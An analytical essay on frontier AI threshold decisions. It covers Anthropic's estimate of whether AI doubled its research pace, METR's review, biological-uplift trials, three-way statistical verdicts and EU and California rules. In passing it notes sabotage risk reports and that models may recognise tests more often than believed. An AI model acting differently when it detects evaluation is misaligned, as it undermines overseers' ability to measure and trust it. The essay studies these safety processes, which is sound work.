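In August 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress, and the company's best estimate was slightly less than double. Anthropic and other developers had faced similarly close decisions about biological weapons since May 2025. In most of these cases, more runs of the same tests would not have settled the question, because either the tests were too far removed from the danger or careful readers could disagree about what the threshold meant.

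### A threshold at twice the earlier pace

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes a threshold for models that automate research, and there are two ways to cross it. One is for the models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

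- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- In the policy's words, "it is plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering, and not to factors such as more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

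Once its models cross this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, and submit its findings to at least one outside reviewer.

This determination depends on an estimate of the ratio between two rates of progress, rather than on tasks that a model passes or fails, and the threshold is a ratio of 2.

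A footnote defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would give in two. Suppose that in a normal year, training compute triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a 9-fold overall gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. Without the footnote, a reader might have taken "double" to mean an 18-fold gain, a much lower threshold that takes only about 1.3 years to reach at the old pace.

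The threshold does not refer to researchers' productivity either, which would have to rise by much more than a factor of two. In the policy's example, if compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or three years' worth of improvement at the old pace. Cotra similarly estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If progress on methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, it grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. A company whose researchers work several times as fast as before could therefore still be below the threshold.

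### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. The company's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

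METR read a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

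An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. Anthropic's public wording was accurate in that its best estimate was below 2, but readers could not learn from it that the company considered a value above 2 plausible. As with Model B, they could easily take an undecided result as evidence that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

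METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning of danger, so a model can cross it before the danger is high.

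### Measuring the pace of progress

METR also published its own estimate in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made it. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

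The main published figure relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

On this index, the difference between improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate and improving at twice that rate is tiny. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the earlier trend at about 15 points a year, and doubling that would require about 30.5, so the two rates would differ by only 1.5 points after a year. dprkay also noticed that two of Anthropic's unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by 1.6 or 1.7 points, probably because each pair consists of two versions of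 the same underlying model. Those differences are larger than the 1.5 points that determine whether the rate has doubled.

The estimate also depends on including unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that one of these, "Model 2", appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's top Mythos model, and that the company had no plans to release it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz explains that someone who saw only the public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation, and Mowshowitz says they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model), to about 1.9.

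A jump followed by faster growth is still possible. dprkay found that the data fit this pattern quite well if the trend after Mythos is 1.63 times as steep as before. It is unclear whether that would meet the threshold. The total could reach two years' worth of progress if Anthropic counts the whole year, including the jump, but the current rate alone is well short of double the earlier rate.

The published estimates are as follows:

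| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, cited by Mowshowitz | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, cited by Mowshowitz | about 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
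| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's trend after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

### Why an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 supports neither verdict

METR's interval extends well below and well above 2, so at the usual 95 percent level we can't conclude either that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or that it had not. An estimate of 1.9 would be unremarkable if the true ratio were exactly 2. The data are also compatible with a ratio of 1.6, which is clearly too low, or 2.5, which is clearly high enough.

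If we had no prior view about the ratio, we can turn the interval into a rough probability. The upper end is 0.9 above the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 0.46 in that direction. The threshold of 2 is 0.1 above the estimate, or about a fifth of a standard error, so the true ratio has roughly a 40 percent chance of exceeding it. By the decision rule, that justifies responding unless a false alarm is more than two-thirds as bad as a miss.

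Waiting for more data would take years. Suppose that *n* models appear at regular intervals over *T* years, and that their scores scatter around a straight trend with standard deviation *σ*. The standard error of the slope is then about

*σ* × √12 / (*T* × √*n*)

If models keep appearing at the same rate, *n* grows in proportion to *T*, so the error falls in proportion to 1/*T*^1.5. For an estimate of 1.9 to exclude 2, the upper part of the interval would have to shrink from 0.9 to less than 0.1, which is a factor of more than nine. This requires a period at least 9^(2/3) ≈ 4.3 times as long. Anthropic would need more than four years of data at a constant pace instead of one, and the pace is unlikely to stay constant for that long.

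Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that Anthropic knows the earlier rate exactly. Anthropic has to estimate that rate from the models it built before October 2025, and it can't go back and build more. Running each model on more benchmark questions would make its score more precise but wouldn't increase the number of models, just as repeating runs on a fixed set of tasks doesn't increase the number of tasks.

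Sample size is therefore an obstacle in this case, but not the only one. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data, and a larger sample wouldn't resolve which analysis is right. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

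The policy's wording adds to the uncertainty because Anthropic has to choose a baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly. If Anthropic's fastest three generations improved at 17 index points a year instead of 15, the current 29 points a year would be only 1.7 times the baseline.

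Finally, the index is a proxy for what the policy calls "AI aggregate capabilities". It measures performance on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely this is linked to capability in the wider world. Some of the benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which could hide recent gains. Even a perfectly measured ratio of 2.1 on the index would not establish whether aggregate capabilities were improving at twice the old rate.

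### What caused the acceleration

The second part of the threshold is about causes. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one, instead of about 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it announced in April 2026, to human research.

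Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may instead be a delayed effect of training models to reason at length, as the blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its public capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that developers started this kind of training. nostalgebraist argues that this was mainly an acceleration in OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it.

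This doesn't rule out a crossing, because the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and both explanations may be plausible. It matters more for judging whether the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A new training method could raise the pace just once, whereas AI that speeds up the development of better AI could keep raising it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

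Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on this point because METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Cotra notes that they also covered METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. The published estimate of 1.9 is only part of the case for a speed-up, and readers can't tell how much stronger or weaker the complete case is.

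### Crossed, about to cross, or plausibly across

Cotra concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. That same week, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had said in its review that a crossing was plausible for the July models.

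These conclusions differ partly because the policy can be read in more than one way. If "double" means "about double", an estimate of 1.9 is enough and Cotra is right. If the ratio has to be at least 2, the published data don't show whether it is. The policy also applies when Anthropic "expects" double the rate of progress, which could mean that it believes the current rate is double or that it foresees a doubling. On the second reading, Anthropic could cross the threshold before its progress had doubled, and a company that says it may imminently meet the threshold is close to expecting that it will.

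On the published evidence, METR's "plausible" is the most accurate of these descriptions. Cotra's reading has a practical advantage, though, because some of the measures the policy describes for Anthropic to take at the threshold, such as developing new kinds of security, take a long time. If Anthropic waited until the whole interval was above 2, it would start them late, perhaps after the pace had increased again.

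### Safeguards for a biological threshold nobody could rule out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards that its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had clearly ruled out this capability in its previous models but could no longer do so for Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had the capability, and it accepted that the safeguards might prove unnecessary.

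When Anthropic explained its policy rewrite in February 2026, it still had not determined whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological risk, and it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, because the tests are only a proxy for that risk. Studies of real laboratory work are more informative, but they take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results arrive.

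In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. The tasks were harmless, but together they modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. Only about nine people finished in total, so the difference is very weak evidence about the effect of AI access.

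The results for individual tasks were somewhat more favourable to AI. Pooling them, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent Bayesian interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a modest hindrance to a gain of more than two and a half times. The policy doesn't specify how large a gain counts as "significantly help". If the threshold were a 1.5-fold or twofold gain, the trial would not show whether the models had reached it.

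A larger sample would have helped here. Suppose that 6.6 percent of novices can complete the whole sequence with the internet alone and that AI doubles this rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many participants as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Even then, the trial would have tested only what novices could do with models from mid-2025, so its results might not apply to better-trained users or to the models available when the results came out.

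### A higher threshold and a change of words

Anthropic has a second, higher threshold, called CB-2 in its system cards, for novel chemical and biological weapons whose effects could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model used to cross this threshold if it could "significantly help" the people who might make such weapons. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to making them. The Next Web reports that in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models may provide significant uplift to these people but do not meet the new threshold.

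The same models might therefore have crossed the threshold as Anthropic previously worded it. More testing could not settle this, because the answer depends on which definition applies and how much help counts as significant.

A good argument for the change is that the new definition is more specific and gives assessors much more to work with than "significantly help". The policy describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Assessors have to judge whether the model would enable this team to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. They can at least ask what those specialists contribute and check whether a model can supply it.

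The disadvantage is that Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach when its models may already have met the old version. A threshold offers little protection if the developer moves it whenever a model gets close. An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer has corrected a badly worded threshold or relaxed it, since both can result in the same new text.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In a commentary on the model, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in capability before it happened. A test designed around how current models help specialists may miss a new way in which a later model could replace them, which is a separate problem from sampling error.

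### A survey of staff

Before the dispute over the factor of two, Anthropic had relied partly on its employees' opinions to judge whether its models could automate research. Its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 included a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support the company's conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

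A unanimous answer from a small sample can still leave considerable uncertainty about the whole group. If a company asks 16 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all of them say no, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of all employees who would say yes runs from 0 to 19 percent. Even asking every employee would show only what they believed. METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 trial, it found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

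The survey used a small sample and a poor proxy, and adding respondents would help only with the first problem. METR also objected that Anthropic's overall argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic was having trouble ruling out that possibility.

Much of the other evidence in the February report was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites for AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, whose results Anthropic only summarised. Anthropic had shared some of this material with METR in other collaborations, but other readers had to trust Anthropic's interpretation of it.

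### How other developers handle cases they cannot rule out

In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision much like Anthropic's when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the agent as having reached its "High" level in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As with Opus 4, the main obstacle to a definite answer was how much the available tests differed from the real task.

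Google DeepMind builds in a buffer by setting an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Because a later version might reach that level within months, Google DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards. The company still had to decide whether Gemini had reached the critical level, but a mistake would have mattered less because the work on safeguards was already under way.

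The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in 2025 that sets a yellow line and a red line for each risk. Under the framework, a developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment if a model is in the yellow zone between the two lines, and suspend development or deployment if the model is beyond the red line. When the laboratory tested a range of models on biology and chemistry, it reported that it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone, and that any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Running the same tests again would not provide that threat modelling, which has to explain how a model's knowledge could lead to harm.

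## What a report should say about a result near the threshold

When an evaluation ends as Model B's did, the developer still has to report the result, and the wording affects what it must do next. It could give a yes-or-no verdict, which keeps an if-then promise binding. It could add a third verdict, "undecided", which describes the data better. Or it could publish an overall risk assessment that treats the threshold as one of several considerations, as Anthropic has done since February 2026.

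### The case for yes or no

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a developer can answer "perhaps" when asked whether a model has the capability, nobody can tell from such a commitment what the developer will do.

Forcing a verdict also gets safeguards built. Anthropic hoped its policy would push its staff to build safeguards by making them a condition of launching a model, and it counts this as one of the policy's successes. To meet its standard for biological and chemical weapons, it developed filters that screen both what users ask and what the model answers.

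If a report must say either "crossed" or "not crossed", it will be wrong almost half the time when the model is close to the threshold. The developer also has a motive to err towards "not crossed". Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, that Anthropic itself argued its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

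We can avoid much of this trouble by asking instead whether the evaluation has shown the success rate to be below *t*. We can always answer that question because it depends only on the results, even when we have no reliable way to find out whether the rate is above *t*. A developer can promise stronger safeguards unless the evaluation has shown the rate to be below *t*, and this promise is as binding as the original one.

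According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, which might miss new risks or be too cautious, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This change put the burden of proof on the developer but did not define what result would fail to meet it.

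### A third verdict

The three-way rule compares the whole confidence interval with the threshold value:

- If the whole interval lies above *t*, the verdict is "above".
- If the whole interval lies below *t*, the verdict is "below".
- Otherwise, the verdict is "undecided".

The rule limits errors for every model, however close it is to the threshold. Suppose the success rate *p* is at or below *t*, so a verdict of "above" would be wrong. The rule gives that verdict only if every value in the interval is greater than *t*, in which case the interval doesn't contain *p*. A valid 95 percent interval misses the true rate in at most 5 percent of evaluations, so the wrong verdict occurs at most that often. The same reasoning limits wrong verdicts of "below". The developer doesn't need to know the margin, but it needs to fix the number of tasks in advance or use a confidence sequence.

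With 100 tasks and a threshold of 0.5, the Wilson interval gives "above" for 60 or more successes and "below" for 40 or fewer. The next table shows how often each verdict occurs.

| Success rate | "Above" | "Undecided" | "Below" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 percent | 82 percent | 18 percent |
| 0.49 | 2 percent | 94 percent | 4 percent |
| 0.51 | 4 percent | 94 percent | 2 percent |
| 0.55 | 18 percent | 82 percent | 0.2 percent |
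| 0.70 | 99 percent | 1 percent | almost never |

The simple rule that returned "crossed" for 51 or more successes missed a model with a true success rate of 0.51 in 46 percent of evaluations. The three-way rule wrongly puts that model below the threshold in only 2 percent, but it usually reaches no verdict. Because the Wilson interval is approximate, the three-way rule reaches a verdict on a model at exactly 0.5 in 5.7 percent of evaluations, slightly more than the nominal 5 percent.

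Even with this guarantee, more than 5 percent of "above" verdicts can be wrong. If a developer tested 40 models at 0.49 and one at 0.70, it could expect about 0.7 false "above" verdicts and one true one, so roughly four in ten would be wrong.

### When "undecided" becomes an excuse

If nothing changes after an "undecided" verdict, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards could improve its chances by testing on fewer tasks. With 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 0.70 ends up undecided about 1 percent of the time. With 20 tasks, a verdict of "above" requires at least 15 successes, and the same model ends up undecided 58 percent of the time.

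Before testing, the developer must commit to what it will do if the result is undecided and when it will test again. If the default is to apply the stronger safeguards, a weak test costs the developer money, which gives it a reason to run a better one. This default also makes sense when a missed crossing is much worse than a false alarm.

Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It then found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and said that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold, but published the sabotage report anyway because it had promised one whatever the verdict. This promise was easy to keep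 because writing a report is much less disruptive than delaying a release.

Besides setting a retest date, the developer should plan a retest that addresses the main source of uncertainty, with more tasks or better ones. Otherwise the second test may be undecided for the same reason as the first. The plan should also cover successor models, because a developer could otherwise skip every retest by replacing the model. The default action should therefore apply to the new model until a test shows that it is below the threshold.

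Repeated testing raises the risk of wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold. A model just above the threshold has about a 2.5 percent chance of a false "below" on each test. If the developer tests it up to five times on fresh tasks and removes the safeguards after the first "below", the chance of removing them wrongly is about 12 percent. The developer has to divide its allowance for error among the tests it plans to run.

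### The case for an overall risk assessment

A threshold result is an incomplete guide to danger, even when it is certain. If the threshold is a success rate of 0.5, a model at 0.51 with strong safeguards may well be less dangerous than one at 0.49 with none. An overall assessment can include safeguards, likely attackers and evidence that success rates don't capture, and it need not change sharply when a score moves by one task.

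Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, with odds given in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

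Anthropic made the change mainly because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Another reason was that thresholds were ambiguous. The company had hoped that crossing one would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but its case was weak because it was unsure whether it had crossed one. It also came to regard fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid".

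Critics object that the new policy loosens Anthropic's commitments. Williams and Freund say dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and they doubt that a report of high risk would get the same reaction. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

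Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. The old promise had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching a threshold without equivalent ones. If the company had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. They think it is better for the company to admit the limits of a promise than to keep one it would not follow. The new policy also still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

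Events since then support both sides. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its non-binding goals almost three months early. The goal was to find weaknesses in its biological filters better than outside bounty hunters could. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A developer can evidently act without a binding promise. But Anthropic judged for itself that it had met the goal, and the pause was voluntary, so outsiders could not have predicted the pause from a threshold or insisted on it.

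An overall assessment also needs a cut-off. Anthropic still has to release a model or hold it back, so some level of assessed risk must be too high. A threshold policy states the cut-off beforehand, whereas readers of a Risk Report learn only which side of it the company thinks the risk is on. The two approaches can work together if the report gives a three-way verdict for each threshold and the policy attaches a fixed minimum response to each verdict. The wider assessment could then justify doing more than the minimum, but not less.

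### What the report needs

Readers can't check any verdict unless the report gives the details behind it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that its threshold for automated research had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. The company based the determination on what it expected from future models, but did not specify which models, how much acceleration it expected or when.

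An entry about a threshold should include the following:

- The quantity measured and the elicitation budget. A score applies only to the tools, attempts and computing power that the testers used, and readers need to compare these with what an attacker might have.
- The threshold value and the result that would have triggered it, both fixed before the first run. Otherwise the developer can choose a convenient cut-off once it knows the score. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about criteria for acceptable risk, which developers should not be able to adjust just before a release.
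- The margin chosen before testing, meaning the smallest distance from the threshold at which the evaluation was likely to reach a verdict. This reveals whether an undecided result was bad luck or almost inevitable.
- An interval that covers task sampling. An interval based only on repeated runs of the same tasks would be too narrow for a threshold that concerns all tasks of that kind.
- A separate allowance for errors that more runs do not reduce, such as weak elicitation and an imperfect proxy. These allowances are judgements, and readers who disagree with them should be able to substitute their own. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that those in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer in its policy.
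- The default action if the result is undecided, with a retest date. This prevents the developer from gaining by leaving the question open.
- The person or body that decides, and anyone who can overrule them. People under pressure to launch a model may read a close result differently from people who are not.

### Entries for Model A and Model B

Suppose that both models took a test of hacking ability. The scores are the same as before, and the other details are invented. The developer would first publish a plan:

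> *Plan, March 1.* We will measure how often the model completes a simulated network intrusion in one attempt, with 10 million tokens, standard security tools and no fine-tuning. We will draw 100 tasks at random and run each once. The threshold is a completion rate of 0.5 on real networks. We allow 0.10 in either direction for the difference between simulated and real networks, and another 0.12 upwards for what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning and better tools. We will report "above" for 70 or more completed tasks, "below" for 19 or fewer, and "undecided" otherwise. We chose margins of 0.27 above the threshold and 0.37 below it. At or beyond those margins, the test has about a 95 percent chance or better of returning "above" or "below" rather than "undecided". We will apply our stronger safeguards from the day of release unless the result is "below". The head of evaluations signs the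 result, and only the board's risk committee can grant an exception.

The entry for Model A could then be short:

> *Model A, April 10.* The model completed 70 of 100 tasks. The 95 percent interval for its success rate on tasks of this kind is 0.60 to 0.78. With our allowances, its success rate on real networks could be from just over 0.50 to 1.00. Our verdict is "above". With one fewer success, the verdict would have been "undecided", and we would have applied the same safeguards, which are now in force. We plan no retest. The head of evaluations signed this verdict, and nobody requested an exception.

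Model B needs a fuller explanation, because readers are more likely to misunderstand the result:

> *Model B, April 10.* The model completed 52 of 100 tasks. The 95 percent interval for its success rate on tasks of this kind is 0.42 to 0.62. With our allowances, its success rate on real networks could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.84. Our verdict is "undecided". This result is not evidence that the model is below the threshold. We are applying the stronger safeguards from release. More tasks of the same kind would not settle the question, because even if we knew the simulated rate was exactly 0.52, our allowances would leave a range from 0.42 to 0.74. We will therefore retest by September 1 on networks copied from real organisations, after fine-tuning the model for this work. Any successor will have the same safeguards until a test shows that it is below the threshold. The head of evaluations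 signed this verdict, and nobody requested an exception.

The allowances widen the range of undecided scores from 41 to 59 to 20 to 69. A reader who thinks the proxy could be off by 0.15 would move Model A to "undecided", while Model B would be undecided even without allowances. The 95 percent applies only to the sampling interval. A similar figure for the wider range would require a probability for the judgements behind it.

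### What frameworks and laws require

Published frameworks fall well short of this standard. The non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that covers thresholds.

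Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, regulators could enforce the Act against them from August 2026. The code's safety rules apply to the most advanced models, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes as those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The next table compares the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*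 with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Item | EU code of practice | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and elicitation | How the developer ran, scored and elicited each evaluation, with at least five random samples of the model's work | Evaluation results and other evidence for each model |
| Threshold and trigger | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached | Thresholds mostly in words, without detailed evaluations fixed in advance |
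| Margin | A safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" | Not specified |
| Sampling interval | Sample size and statistical power, as examples of good practice | Not specified |
| Other errors | The safety margin must consider weak elicitation, later gains in capability and failures of safeguards | No separate allowance |
| Default action | Do not proceed unless the risk is acceptable | Planned safeguards at each threshold, and delay in some competitive situations |
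| Who decides | Defined responsibilities and an account of how the developer decided | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases |

The code puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable after including a safety margin. But the code sets no size for the margin, so two developers with identical results could reach opposite conclusions and both comply. It does include something like a retest date, since developers must list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail and update their report if one occurs. For their most capable models, they must generally send an update every six months even if none does.

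The public sees much less of this than the regulator does. Developers give the full report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time they release the model, though the office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Developers don't have to publish the full report, and they have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. An outsider might never learn how close a result was to the threshold.

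California's SB 53 relies more on publication. It requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company. Williams and Freund add that the law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The law sets no margin or error rate for threshold decisions. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This could discourage precise promises. If a developer promises stronger safeguards at 60 successes out of 100, anyone with the results can prove a violation. A promise to act when a model can "significantly help" an attacker leaves the developer much more room to argue.
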